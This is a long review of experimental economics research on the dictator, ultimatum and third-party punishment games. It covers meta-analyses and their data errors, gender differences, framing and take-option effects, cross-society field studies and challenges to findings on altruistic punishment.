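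The recipient's identity is the best documented influence on giving. When the recipient is deserving, the share of dictators who keep everything falls below 20% and the share who give everything rises above 20%. Bilén and colleagues found an average gift of 48% to charities, compared with 28% to anonymous people, and suggest that the two versions of the game may measure different things. Gifts to another participant rarely exceed half, which is consistent with dictators following a rule about equal shares. Someone who gives everything to a charity is not following that rule, and altruism is a more natural explanation.

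### Errors in the data and differences in procedure

Zhang and Ortmann (2012), in *A reproduction and replication of Engel's meta-study of dictator game experiments*, repeated Engel's analysis with his data and then with data they had collected themselves, and found his results robust. In their 2014 comment, however, they reported one important exception. Engel had found that also letting dictators take money from the recipient had no significant effect on giving, but with corrected coding, this option reduced giving substantially.

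A later check of the underlying papers found that, of the 445 average gifts for which Engel had a standard error, 286 had a wrong one, and that ten averages were themselves wrong. Five of those ten were suspicious zeros, and only six treatments in the whole collection had an average gift of zero, so most reports of experiments in which nobody gave anything may have been mistakes. The corrections changed the size of many effects but few of Engel's conclusions, mainly the one about revealing the dictator's identity. One likely reason most conclusions held is that the true averages differ so much between experiments that a study's standard error has little influence on its weight.

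The economists who found these errors also read the instructions of every paper to see who decided and who got paid. They found that researchers had used the name "dictator game" for three procedures:

- In the standard protocol, half the participants are dictators and the other half only receive.
- In the interactive protocol, everyone gives to one person and receives from another.
- Under role uncertainty, everyone makes a decision as a dictator, and a random draw then determines whose decisions count.

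The interactive protocol changes the reasons for giving. Suppose everyone in the room starts with $10. If nobody gives, everyone goes home with $10, so a participant who cares only about equality has no reason to give. In the standard protocol, the same participant would give $5, because otherwise she would have $10 and the recipient nothing. If the experimenter doubles every gift, everyone in the interactive protocol can end up with $20 by giving everything, so even a mildly altruistic participant has a good reason to give.

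Engel's corrected data fit this reasoning. Average gifts were lower in the interactive protocol than in the standard one, and they rose more steeply with the multiplier. The positive effect of multipliers in the table above seems to come mainly from the interactive experiments. Gifts were also slightly lower under role uncertainty, where a dictator's incentives are the same as in the standard protocol, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Experiments designed to compare the protocols found differences in both directions. People gave more in the interactive version in one online sample and less in other American samples.

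Separating the protocols also revealed a significant effect of real payment, which Engel had missed. This agrees with the difference between paid and unpaid dictators in the 1994 experiment. In Flage's data on games where dictators take money instead of giving it, dictators took less when the money was imaginary.

### The gender gap

Whether women give more than men is one of the most studied questions about the dictator game, and it shows how little most individual experiments can reveal about differences between groups. Engel estimated from published results that women give 5.8 percentage points more. Published results may exaggerate the gap, since researchers who find no difference may not mention it. Bilén and colleagues therefore asked researchers for their raw data, including data from studies of other questions. They obtained 15,016 individual decisions from 53 papers.

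Women gave 4 points more than men overall. The gap was 2.3 points when the recipient was an anonymous person and 10.9 points when it was a charity. The charity gap falls to 8 points without one paper in which dictators had to give all or nothing. Bilén and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, and papers with gender in the title did not report larger gaps than other papers. However, the team did not search systematically for unpublished work.

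In games with an anonymous recipient, the true gap between women's and men's giving varied between experimental conditions with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The prediction interval therefore runs from about −4 to 9 points, so even if women give more on average, men may well give more in some settings.

The median paper on this version of the game had 130 participants. Bilén and colleagues calculated that a study of that size has only a 9% chance of finding a significant difference if the true gap is 2.3 points. A study would need about 3,200 participants to have an 80% chance. Studies with gender in the title had a median of 191 participants and a 10% chance.

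A significant result from such a small study is almost bound to be misleading. If individual gifts have a standard deviation of 23 points, as in these data, the difference between 65 women and 65 men has a standard error of 4.1 points. The difference therefore has to reach 8 points to be significant, which is three and a half times the true gap. About one in fifteen of the significant results would point in the wrong direction. Small samples would produce many contradictory findings on their own, so the ones in this literature don't need elaborate explanations. The same problem affects other comparisons between groups of dictators. Testing whether an AI agent gives 2 points more than people also requires thousands of human decisions, however many times the agent plays.

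### Who is watching, and whose money it is

The most serious criticism of the dictator game is that people may give because they are in an experiment. A participant who has just received $10 from a researcher and whose only task is to decide how much to give away may conclude that the researcher expects her to give something. The researcher may also know who she is, even if the recipient never will.

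Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith tested this in 1994 by hiding the dictators' choices from the experimenter as well. In the procedure Bolton and colleagues describe, most dictators received an envelope with ten $1 bills and ten slips of paper. Each privately kept any ten items, left the other ten inside and dropped the envelope into a common box. A few envelopes contained only paper from the start, so an envelope without money did not prove that anyone had been selfish. Two thirds of the dictators gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half, whereas only about a fifth gave nothing in the comparable $10 game of 1994. A simplified version, without the paper-only envelopes or the student supervisor, produced similar results.

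Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people's concern for others may be largely concern about what others will know. But their procedure differed from the ordinary game in more than secrecy, and its envelopes, slips of paper and elaborate instructions may have led participants to think that selfishness was acceptable or even expected. When Bolton and colleagues tested the effect of observation directly, they found none, and they attributed the differences between experiments mainly to the written instructions. Engel found no clear effect of this kind of anonymity either, except for weak evidence of lower giving once he accounted for repeated play. The large drop in 1994 is therefore poor evidence that most giving is done to impress the experimenter, and much better evidence that presenting the same choice differently can more than triple the share of people who give nothing.

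Bolton and Zwick (1995) reported even less generosity. In their "impunity game", a player chose between an equal split of $4 and a split in her own favour. The other player could refuse the unequal split, but only he would lose money by doing so. Each player made this choice ten times, with a new partner each time. In the last five rounds, everyone chose the unequal split in every game, although the experimenter could see what they did.

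Bolton and colleagues later found an explanation, which is that dictators decide how much to give out of all the money available in the session, not out of the money in each game. In the impunity game, the unequal splits left the other player between $0.20 and $1.80. Somebody who always chose them still left $10 out of $40 over the ten rounds, or 25%, which is about what dictators usually give. Bolton and colleagues also found that dictators with several recipients made little effort to treat them equally. This is hard to explain if each gift expresses a concern for fairness to its recipient, but it makes more sense if people want to give something and then feel free to keep the rest.

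Dictators also tend to give less when they have earned the role or the money. In another treatment, Hoffman and colleagues described the dictator as a seller who sets a price, and gave this role to the students who scored best in a quiz. These students gave considerably less than ordinary dictators, and their choices did not clearly differ from those in the secret version. The market language alone can't explain this, because sellers chosen at random gave about as much as ordinary dictators. Engel's regressions also show smaller gifts from earned money, and Lehtinen notes that a 2022 meta-analysis by Umer and colleagues found the same.

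Ordinary giving can still be real despite this result. Many people think that someone who worked for her money has a better claim to it than someone who received it by chance, and they may be applying this principle when they keep what they earned. But the result means the 28% describes only how people divide money they did nothing to get. An AI agent that manages a client's salary or savings is in a different position, and being generous with that money might even breach its duty.

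### Games without a visible experiment

People who don't know they are in an experiment can't be trying to please the experimenter, but few studies use such participants. Only 6% of the decisions that Bilén and colleagues collected came from field experiments, and participants in some of those may have known about the research.

Two studies with unsuspecting participants reached opposite results. In Winking and Mizer (2013), a stranger gave casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas, who could have shared them with another person nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any. Stoop (2014) ran a dictator game by post in the Netherlands and found that people who did not know they were in an experiment were about as generous as participants in the laboratory.

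The two settings differ in too many ways to say which feature is responsible. Sharing a present with a stranger at a bus stop would be odd in most places, while someone who gets a letter is at least expected to respond in some way. Together the studies show that giving doesn't depend entirely on knowing about the experiment, and that the laboratory average doesn't carry over to every situation in which someone could share money.

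### Adding an option to take

List (2007) and Bardsley (2008) made the best-known case against the usual interpretation by adding a take option, which let the dictator take money from the recipient as well as give it. All the choices from the ordinary game were still available.

In List's experiment, about 70% of dictators gave something in the ordinary game, about 35% when they could also take $1, and about 10% when they could take up to $5. Standard theories of social preferences predict that the option to take money will hardly affect people who give. A dictator who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing can still do either, so adding a more selfish option gives her no reason to change her mind.

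These results only partly support the Tobit model. Some people who give nothing want to take, as the model assumes. But the model also implies that people who want to give a positive amount will keep giving it, and most of them stopped.

Bardsley found the same tendency and suggested that dictator giving may be an artefact of the experiment. A participant who can only give can infer from the options that the task is about giving. If she can also take, giving nothing is a moderate choice between giving and taking. Other experimenters have since confirmed the effect. Cappelen and colleagues (2013) found it among adults from the general population in Denmark, even when there was no doubt about who was entitled to the money. The corrected meta-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann also shows lower giving when participants can take.

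The meaning of the finding is more controversial. It clearly refutes the idea that a gift of $2 reveals a fixed value that the dictator places on the recipient's money. It does not show that giving is meaningless, because people also judge each other's behaviour by the alternatives available, as ultimatum responders do. Dictators may judge their own behaviour in the same way and want to keep some distance from the most selfish choice on offer. In the ordinary game they have to give something to do this, but with a take option they only have to refrain from taking.

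### Describing the same choice as taking

Flage's meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions shows that dictators are more generous when the game involves taking. This doesn't contradict the results above, because Flage studied a taking frame and excluded experiments with a take option. In a taking frame, the money starts with the recipient, and the dictator decides how much of it to take. The possible final divisions are the same as in the ordinary game. The table shows the difference for a sum of $10, with the recipient having an additional $3 in the version with a take option.

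| Version | Dictator starts with | Recipient starts with | Dictator can end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | $10 | $0 | $0 to $10 |
| Taking frame | $0 | $10 | $0 to $10 |
| Take option | $10 | $3 | $0 to $13 |

A taking frame describes the same choices differently, while a take option adds more selfish ones. In the experiments that Flage compared, dictators gave 27.5% of the money in the ordinary game and left recipients 35.5% in the taking frame, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

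Both effects make sense if people find it worse to take money than not to give it. In the taking frame, a dictator who wants all the money has to take it from someone else, so she leaves more. When the game adds an option to take, keeping her whole $10 looks decent by comparison, so she gives less.

The distinction may also explain why Engel missed the effect of the take option. Lehtinen describes Engel's variable for taking as covering games in which the recipient starts with the money, which is a taking frame. If the variable also covered games with a take option, the opposite effects of the two designs would have partly cancelled out.

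The 8-point difference in Flage's averages is probably too high for the most common kind of dictator game. The effect was much larger when players had earned the money and when the recipient was a charity. For ordinary recipients, unearned money and normal stakes, his first regression gives an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or just under 4 points if individual gifts have a standard deviation of 25 points. Single experiments are usually too small to detect such an effect. In Flage's overview, 14 studies reported significantly more generosity in the taking frame, three reported significantly less, and 16 found no significant difference.

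Flage found no sign of publication bias, and a second statistical method that is less sensitive to it gave the same average effect. The results still varied considerably, and 70% of the variation was due to something other than sampling error. He did not register his analysis in advance. He also left out two of the three studies with significantly negative effects, which was reasonable because their participants could reciprocate or punish each other and so were not playing a plain dictator game.

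In *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game*, Chowdhury et al. (2017) reported that women left recipients notably more in the taking frame than in the giving frame, while men did not change their behaviour significantly. The study had 70 participants, far too few to compare the frame's effect on women and men precisely. Von Blanckenburg and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and found no such difference between the sexes.

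Korenok and colleagues (2018) found more direct evidence that people dislike taking. They let dictators choose between a giving game and a taking game with the same possible payments. Most preferred the giving game and were willing to give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking, just as some people will pay to leave a dictator game. A taking frame may therefore produce larger gifts only when people can't avoid the decision.

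## The games across societies and subject pools since 2001

Most of the averages for the ultimatum and dictator games come from university students in rich countries. To find out how far they apply elsewhere, Joseph Henrich and a group of anthropologists and economists ran the games with foragers, herders, farmers and people in fishing villages. In both their field experiments and the meta-analyses, no society studied so far behaves purely selfishly. But the two conflict on whether dictators in richer, more market-based societies give more or less.

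### The first round

Henrich ran an ultimatum game among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who offered far less than students usually do. This led to a larger project, and in 2001 Henrich and his colleagues reported results from 15 small-scale societies, where average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake. Self-interest alone could not explain the behaviour in any of the 15, and the societies differed much more than groups of students had. Proposers offered more in societies where people took more part in markets.

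The first round had clear weaknesses. Procedures differed between sites. Responders generally reacted only to the offer they received, which left little data on low offers in some societies. The link with markets depended partly on the anthropologists' own ranking of the societies.

### A stricter second round

Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, reported a second round with 1,762 people from 15 populations on five continents. These included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and wage workers in Accra, with students at Emory University and other adults in Missouri for comparison. The team added the dictator game and third-party punishment and made the procedure much more uniform:

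- The sum was one day's local wage everywhere.
- Translators put the scripts into the local language and back again to catch errors.
- People waiting to play could not discuss the game.
- Each player had to answer at least two test questions in a row correctly.
- Responders and observers used the strategy method, with offers in steps of 10%.

In every population, responders refused less often as offers rose from nothing to half. But the share who refused low offers varied widely. Fewer than 15% of people would refuse an offer of 10% in five societies, while more than 60% would in four populations. Henrich and colleagues also give an overall refusal rate of 56.5%, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. If all the samples had been the same size, the overall rate would have been below 56% even if everyone in the four strictest populations had refused.

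Because of these differences, the offer that would have earned a proposer the most money was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two. The best offer according to the pooled rejection curve, about a third, is therefore a poor choice in many places. Average offers in this round ran from roughly a quarter to half of the sum, so proposers in the eight populations where 10% was best offered far more than they needed to. They may have been generous or overestimated the risk of refusal.

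Some people also refused generous offers. In six of the 14 non-student populations, refusals became more common again as offers rose above half, and in two of them about half the sample or more would have refused the entire sum. Other researchers have found such refusals in Russia and China, and milder versions among American and European students. The simplest formula for inequity aversion, in which the responder minds only getting less than the other player, can't produce this pattern.

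In the third-party game, the observer could pay a tenth of a day's wage to take three tenths from the dictator. Two thirds of observers would pay if the dictator gave nothing. The share was about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza, and over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. In every society, observers punished less often as gifts approached half the stake.

Differences between populations accounted for 34% of the variation in the lowest offer that responders would accept. Sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth accounted for about 7 more percentage points. For observers, the figures were 38% and 3 points. So a person's society predicts their behaviour better than these personal characteristics combined, but most of the variation is between people in the same society.

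In societies where third parties punished more, people also gave more in the dictator game. Where the average gift that observers demanded was 10 points higher, dictators gave 2 to 3 points more, depending on how Henrich and colleagues analysed the data. The three confidence intervals together run from 0.3 to 5 points. The result fits the theory that punishment keeps norms of generosity stable, but doesn't show that punishment causes generosity, since another factor could affect both.

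In 2010 the team used the second round to test the market link again. This time they measured the share of their calories that people bought, instead of relying on rankings. Communities that bought more of their food made larger offers, and larger communities punished more. People who belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam) also tended to offer more, though not on every measure.

### Punishment in small and large societies

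People in a small camp know each other and can often avoid a cheat. People in a large society often meet strangers whose reputation they don't know, so punishment by bystanders could be more useful there. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues tested this idea in *More ‘altruistic’ punishment in larger societies* (2007) on the 12 non-student societies that had played the third-party game. They compared the size of the typical camp, village or town with the average minimum gift, meaning the smallest gift that observers would leave unpunished. The table shows seven of the 12.

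| Society | Typical local group | Average minimum gift |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33 | 6% |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | 100 | 19% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 230 | 4% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 242 | 31% |
| Isanga (Tanzania) | 1,500 | 31% |
| Gusii (Kenya) | 3,580 | 41% |
| Accra (Ghana) | 2,000,000 | 26% |

Larger societies punished more. The correlation between population and punishment is 0.69 in the paper's text and 0.73 in a figure caption. The difference seems to come from which variables were ranked, since ranking both produces the lower number and ranking only population produces approximately the higher one. With 12 societies, the 95% confidence interval for either correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the relationship could be weak or very strong.

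The Shuar and the Au punished more than their size would predict. Marlowe and colleagues point out that both had been at war until a few decades earlier, and that groups that enforce their norms do better in war. This may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results. Larger groups also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways. The smallest live by foraging and simple gardening, while the larger ones mostly farm, herd or work for wages. Twelve cases are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

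Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010), in *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation*, found that people in smaller societies gave less as dictators but were just as ready to refuse ultimatum offers. In large societies, people were more likely to punish on someone else's behalf than on their own. In the village of Isanga, for example, fewer than 15% of people would refuse an offer of 10%, yet villagers demanded 31% on average for the recipient when they were observers. Refusing a 10% offer and punishing a dictator each cost a tenth of a day's wage.

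Marlowe and colleagues concluded from the 2007 analysis that third-party punishment sustained by strong reciprocity (cooperating with cooperators and punishing others at a loss to oneself) is not universal among humans. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* summarises a related objection from critics of strong reciprocity, that researchers rarely see third parties in small-scale societies punish at a loss to themselves in real life.

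Ethnographic records suggest that punishment by third parties is common if punishment is defined broadly. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded 3,961 passages about 60 largely non-industrial societies. They estimate that third-party punishment appears in the records of 94% of these societies, and punishment by the victim in 67%. But they count any action that leaves an offender worse off, including gossip, ridicule and the sentences of official institutions. Much of this requires little sacrifice from the punisher, so it does not resolve the critics' doubt that individuals often sacrifice something to punish.

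The passages also support a narrower version of the claim about size. Third-party punishment as a whole was only weakly linked to how a society was organised. Societies with more specialised work and more political integration had more punishment on behalf of the general community and less on behalf of relatives. An anonymous game captures only punishment on behalf of the community, because the observer doesn't know the victim. People who rarely punish in the game may therefore still mind unfairness but leave the matter to the victim's family.

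Large modern societies don't always have high rates of punishment either. *Association Between Polymorphism (5-HTTLPR) of the Serotonin Transporter Gene and Behavioral Response* describes a Japanese sample of 421 people, of whom only 45% ever paid to punish. The procedure differed from the one used in the field, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### Where the meta-analyses agree and disagree

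The field data support Oosterbeek and colleagues' finding that responders' behaviour differs between regions, but not their finding that proposers' behaviour doesn't. This may be because regions are very coarse categories, and averaging a whole continent can hide the difference between a city and a forest village a few hundred kilometres away.

In *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard, Le Gallo, Georgantzis and Tisserand instead compared countries, using both games. They included only standard versions played for real money, from about 30 countries for each game. They measured economic development in three ways: a combination of income, human development and poverty; the share of people with a bank account; and the ease of doing business. The table shows the average offers that their models predict from the first measure. The first two rows come from a model that ignores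 whether the experiment took place in a laboratory or in the field, and the other four from a model that separates the two.

| Setting | Development | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | lowest | 42% | 36% | 6 |
| All | highest | 38% | 21% | 18 |
| Laboratory | lowest | 44% | 30% | 14 |
| Laboratory | highest | 38% | 20% | 18 |
| Field | lowest | 41% | 36% | 5 |
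| Field | highest | 35% | 26% | 8 |

Ultimatum offers hardly depend on development, but dictators give much less in richer countries. Engel had found the same for dictators. (A sentence in the working paper has the gap widening as development falls, but its tables and the abstract of *Social preferences across different populations* as published agree that it narrows.)

The gap between the two games was not statistically significant in the least developed countries, which is weak evidence that fairness alone explains ultimatum offers there. The estimated gap is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13, so the true gap could be zero or about as large as the average gap in the meta-analyses.

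The result for dictators seems to contradict Henrich's project, in which more market-integrated communities gave more, but the two analyses compare different people. The project's adults in Missouri, who bought practically all their food, were among its most generous dictators. In the meta-analysis, the subjects from rich countries are mainly students in laboratories. When Cochard and colleagues' model takes the laboratory into account, the predicted fall in dictator giving from the least to the most developed country shrinks from 16 points to 10.

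It is also possible that both patterns are real. People in villages that trade more may give more than people in isolated villages in the same country, while people in that country as a whole give more than people in a richer one. The figures for bank accounts and income cover whole countries, but a Tsimane village differs from Bolivia's cities in both. The two sources of data probably overlap, since the meta-analysis includes results from Fiji, Tanzania and Papua New Guinea, where Henrich's team worked. Neither side has yet shown how economic development itself affects generosity, and more experiments with ordinary adults in rich countries would help.

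### Students, other adults and online samples

All but one of the laboratory studies in this meta-analysis used students, so its comparison of laboratory and field studies also compares students with mostly other adults. At the same level of development, laboratory dictators gave 4 to 7 points less than those in the field, depending on the measure of development. Laboratory proposers in the ultimatum game offered about 3 points more. The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator giving was therefore 7 to 10 points wider in the laboratory. In the same models, economics students gave another 4 to 6 points less as dictators than other participants.

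The estimates are imprecise because laboratories are concentrated in rich countries. For dictators, the smallest of the three estimates was not statistically significant. Some of the difference between students and villagers may be due to age. Henrich and colleagues left the Emory students out of their comparisons because behaviour in these games keeps changing through the university years and settles only in the mid-twenties. A laboratory may also make people think more about money or the experimenter than a village meeting place does.

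Online samples don't fit either category well. Many online workers are older than students, which should make them more generous as dictators if age is what matters. But they usually play alone, for small sums, and have to trust that the other player is real. None of the estimates above isolates the effects of these differences. Adding 4 to 7 points to a student average would therefore poorly predict what online workers give, and a study that needs an online baseline should recruit people online.

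### How far to trust the field data

In an early criticism reported by The Psychologist, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby warned against reading too much into the 2006 games because they were anonymous. He argued that our ancestors lived in small groups and would hardly ever have punished anyone anonymously, so natural selection could not have adapted people to such situations. This criticism mainly concerns why people punish. Even if they do it only out of habit, the measured rate is still correct for that game, but nobody should treat it as evidence of an instinct for punishing strangers.

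Another worry is that people with little schooling may misunderstand an abstract game. Several Hadza players probably did misunderstand the third-party game, and when Marlowe removed them, the average minimum gift fell from about 6% to zero, which strengthens the contrast with larger societies. Education also explains little of the difference between populations. Together with the other personal characteristics, it accounted for 16% of the variation in responders' minimum offers, less than half of what the populations alone accounted for. Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is also unlikely to explain the refusals of very generous offers.

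The experimenter's influence is harder to rule out. Usually one or two researchers worked in each society, often people the villagers had known for years, so a difference between two societies may partly reflect who ran the games. Fixed scripts reduce this problem but don't change who reads them out or what participants hope to get from that person. Results for the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane were much the same in both rounds, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for their unusual behaviour. But the same anthropologists worked with these groups both times, so the repetition doesn't separate the effect of the society from that of the researcher.

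Work by other teams supports the general pattern. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, in which third-party punishment developed similarly and responded to social norms. The claims about markets, religion and community size have much less independent support. The 2006, 2007 and 2010 papers all analyse the second round of the same project, so they do not independently confirm one another.

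### What "human baseline" can mean

Some contrasts have appeared in every population tested, while the levels vary widely. The table separates the two.

| Behaviour | Where it holds | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Responders refuse less often as offers rise to half | all 15 populations of the second round | under 15% to over 60% refuse an offer of 10% |
| Observers punish less often as gifts rise to half | every society that played the third-party game | 28% to over 90% punish a gift of nothing |
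| Dictators give something on average | every standard study in the 2021 meta-analysis | average gifts from 6% to 47% |
| Proposers offer well above the minimum on average | every standard study in the 2021 meta-analysis | average offers from 25% to 57% |
| Dictators give far less than proposers offer | clearest among students in rich countries | predicted gap of 5 to 18 points |
| Responders accept more than half without objection | typical student groups, but not six of 14 other populations | up to half or more refuse the whole sum |

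The findings in the first two rows are the most likely to apply to people in general. They concern the direction of a response, so they hold despite large differences in how strict people are. Whether people refuse 10% offers differs between societies, so the results don't support a general claim about humans either way.

The findings in the last two rows apply best to the usual participants, though many textbooks present them as general. Similarly, an average of 28% given in the dictator game summarizes past experiments reasonably well, but most of those used students. The figure is too low for many villages and probably for many adults in rich countries. Even among standard anonymous games, study averages span 41 percentage points, though small samples account for some of that spread.

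## Third-party punishment since 2004

In the third-party punishment game, an observer who has lost nothing may pay to punish a dictator who gave another player too little. A responder who refuses a low ultimatum offer, by contrast, is reacting to how someone treated her. Researchers usually cite two findings, that observers punish unfair splits more than fair ones and that about half of observers or more will pay to punish an unfair split. The first finding has appeared repeatedly in games with the standard design, but the share who punish has been much lower in some experiments with other designs. Critics also dispute whether either finding shows concern for strangers.

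### The first experiment

The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher introduced the game in its present form in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). Sixty-six students in Zurich played it once, anonymously, in groups of three. The dictator received 100 points, worth 30 Swiss francs, and could transfer 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of them to the recipient, who had nothing. The observer received 50 points and could spend them to reduce the dictator's points, by three for each point spent. The instructions used the term "deduction points" instead of "punishment". Under the strategy method, observers stated how many points they would spend in response to each of the six possible transfers.

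At every transfer below 50, about 60% of the 22 observers punished. The share of punishers therefore hardly depended on how unfair the dictator was, but the amount they spent did. Observers spent 14 points on average when the dictator gave nothing and almost none when he gave half. Fehr and Fischbacher fitted a straight line to the answers:

points spent = 0.28 × (50 − transfer) − 0.45.

The table shows the averages on this line, with the slightly negative value for an equal split set to zero.

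| Transfer | Observer spends | Dictator loses | Dictator ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 41 | 59 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 32 | 58 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 24 | 56 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 15 | 55 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 7 | 53 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

These averages include the observers who spent nothing. Those who punished a transfer of zero spent about 23 points each, nearly half their money. Even so, a dictator who kept another 10 points lost only 8.4 to punishment, so he gained 1.6. A second observer who punished the same way would have turned this gain into a loss.

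Dictators transferred 24.5 points on average, about as much as dictators give when nobody can punish them. The experiment had only 22 dictators and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the threat of punishment changed how much they gave.

The small sample also makes the punishment rate very uncertain. If 13 of 22 observers punish, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. The evidence that punishment varied with the size of the transfer is much stronger, because each observer responded to all six transfers and the slope was highly significant (p < 0.001).

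### Broken cooperation and direct victims

Fehr and Fischbacher also tested whether observers punish people who fail to cooperate. Two players each had 10 points, which they could keep or send to the other player. The experimenter tripled any points sent. Eleven of 24 observers punished a player who kept her points when her partner had sent his. Only five punished when both players kept their points, and they deducted much less. The player kept her points in both cases, so the observers must have judged that choice partly by what her partner did.

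Two further experiments compared punishment by observers with punishment by victims. In the dictator version, with 92 students, victims spent another 4.5 points on punishment for every 10 points the transfer fell short of half, while observers spent another 2.1. Dictators earned most by splitting equally when the victim could punish them, but by transferring only 10 points when an observer could.

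In the cooperation version, 67% of victims punished a player who kept her points, while 59% of observers punished a player who had taken advantage of a cooperative partner. The amounts of punishment differed far more, at 8.4 points for victims and 3.1 for observers.

Among small-scale societies, people in the larger ones were more willing to punish on behalf of others than for themselves. But this finding comes from comparing refusals in the ultimatum game with punishment in the third-party game, and those decisions differed in more than who the victim was.

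### Unfairness to the recipient or envy of the dictator

The original design makes it hard to tell why observers punish. If the dictator transfers t points, he is ahead of the recipient by 100 − 2t and ahead of the observer by 50 − t. Because the first gap is always twice the second, no one can tell from these data whether an observer minds how the dictator treated the recipient or minds that the dictator has more than she does.

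Inequity aversion explains the punishment without any concern for how the dictator treated the recipient. In the version for three players, the observer gives a weight of α/2 to each point by which she is behind someone and β/2 to each point by which she is ahead. Spending one point costs her 1. It also reduces the dictator's lead over her by 2 and her own lead over the recipient by 1. She therefore punishes an unequal split if

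α + β/2 > 1.

This condition does not depend on the gap between the dictator and the recipient. A third party who strongly dislikes having less than others will punish even if she doesn't care what happens between the other two.

In the cooperation game, when both players kept their points, they had 25 each and the observer had 40, so she had no reason to envy them. Five of the 24 observers punished anyway, which envy can't explain. But the 24 observers spent an average of only 0.6 points on punishment, so this is weak evidence against envy as the main motive.

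### The challenge from Miami

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argued that the standard game exaggerates how willing people are to punish for strangers. They had five objections:

- An observer can only punish or do nothing, so the task itself suggests punishing, and every mistake counts as punishment.
- The other players see the result, so she may punish to impress them.
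- The strategy method presents a series of transfers that differ only in how unfair they are, which may lead her to think that the experimenter expects her answers to vary.
- The same method asks for a decision before anything has happened, and people often misjudge how they will feel.
- People who report anger tend to report envy as well, so a study that measures only anger may mistake one for the other.

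Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien found in 2007 that observers punished less when they were sure nobody would see their decision. When Almenberg and colleagues let observers reward dictators as well as punish them, observers imposed little punishment on dictators who gave nothing.

Pedersen and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid all five problems. Each of 315 students at the University of Miami believed she was playing with two other people, but a computer program made the other players' decisions. All three players started with $5. In the unfair version, the dictator took $4 from the recipient and ended with $9. The student was either the recipient or a witness.

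In a second round, the student and the former dictator each received another $5, and nobody else could see what happened. The student could give the dictator money, do nothing, or destroy some of the dictator's money by paying $1 for every $4 destroyed.

| | Victims | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number who saw unfair behaviour | 61 | 65 |
| Paid to punish | 21 (34%) | 11 (17%) |
| Destroyed at least $4, the amount taken | 13 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

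Victims punished significantly, but the witnesses' net effect on the dictator's money did not differ significantly from zero. Witnesses of unfair behaviour reported more envy than witnesses of fair behaviour but hardly more anger, with average anger of 0.53 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 5 after an adjustment for envy.

Of 65 witnesses, 11 punished the dictator, even though punishment was cheaper than in Zurich and the dictator took money rather than just not giving any, which people usually consider worse. The true rate in this setting is probably between 10% and 28%, which is strong evidence against a fixed punishment rate of 60%.

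Witnesses may still sometimes punish on behalf of strangers, despite the experiment's result. Its main test combined punishments and gifts, so a few generous witnesses could cancel out a few punitive ones, and 65 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Some students may also have treated the second round as a new game in which the first no longer mattered. But this can't fully explain the witnesses' restraint, because victims faced the same second round and punished twice as often.

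The experiment changed so many features together that it can't show which of them lowered the rate. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to know whether third-party punishment would still occur without these features, not how much each contributed.

### Can people predict their own anger?

To test the objection about misjudged feelings, Pedersen and colleagues described the same game to 538 online workers and 394 Miami students and asked how they would feel and act. Those who imagined being witnesses predicted much more anger than real witnesses had reported. Their predictions averaged 1.59 among the online workers and 1.43 among the students, compared with 0.53 for the real witnesses. Of the online workers who imagined being witnesses, 16% predicted that they would destroy at least $4, while 3% of the real witnesses had done so.

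The evidence on feelings is therefore better than the evidence on behaviour. Online workers differ from Miami students in age and many other ways, so the second group is the fairer comparison. Only five of its 85 witnesses (6%) predicted a punishment of at least $4. The difference between that and two out of 65 could easily be due to chance.

Imagining a game also differs from playing it under the strategy method. In Zurich, the observers knew that one of their answers would count for real money, so they had to decide whether they wanted to spend it on punishment. People who overstate their anger in a questionnaire lose no money. Determining whether the strategy method raises punishment requires an experiment with paid decisions under both procedures.

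### Varying the observer's money and the procedure

Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, ran such an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They analysed data from 323 observers who had answered all the questions about the rules correctly. The dictator had 50 cents and either kept everything or gave away half. The observer could spend up to 10 cents, and each cent spent took three cents from the dictator.

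Half the observers received 25 cents, so a selfish dictator ended up with twice as much as they had. The others received 50 cents and had no reason to envy the dictator. Some observers in each group used the strategy method, and the rest reacted to a choice the dictator had already made. The table shows how much observers spent on average to punish a dictator who gave nothing.

| | Observer has 25 cents | Observer has 50 cents |
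|---|---|---|
| Strategy method | 2.3 cents | 1.9 cents |
| Reaction to an actual choice | 2.3 cents | 1.6 cents |

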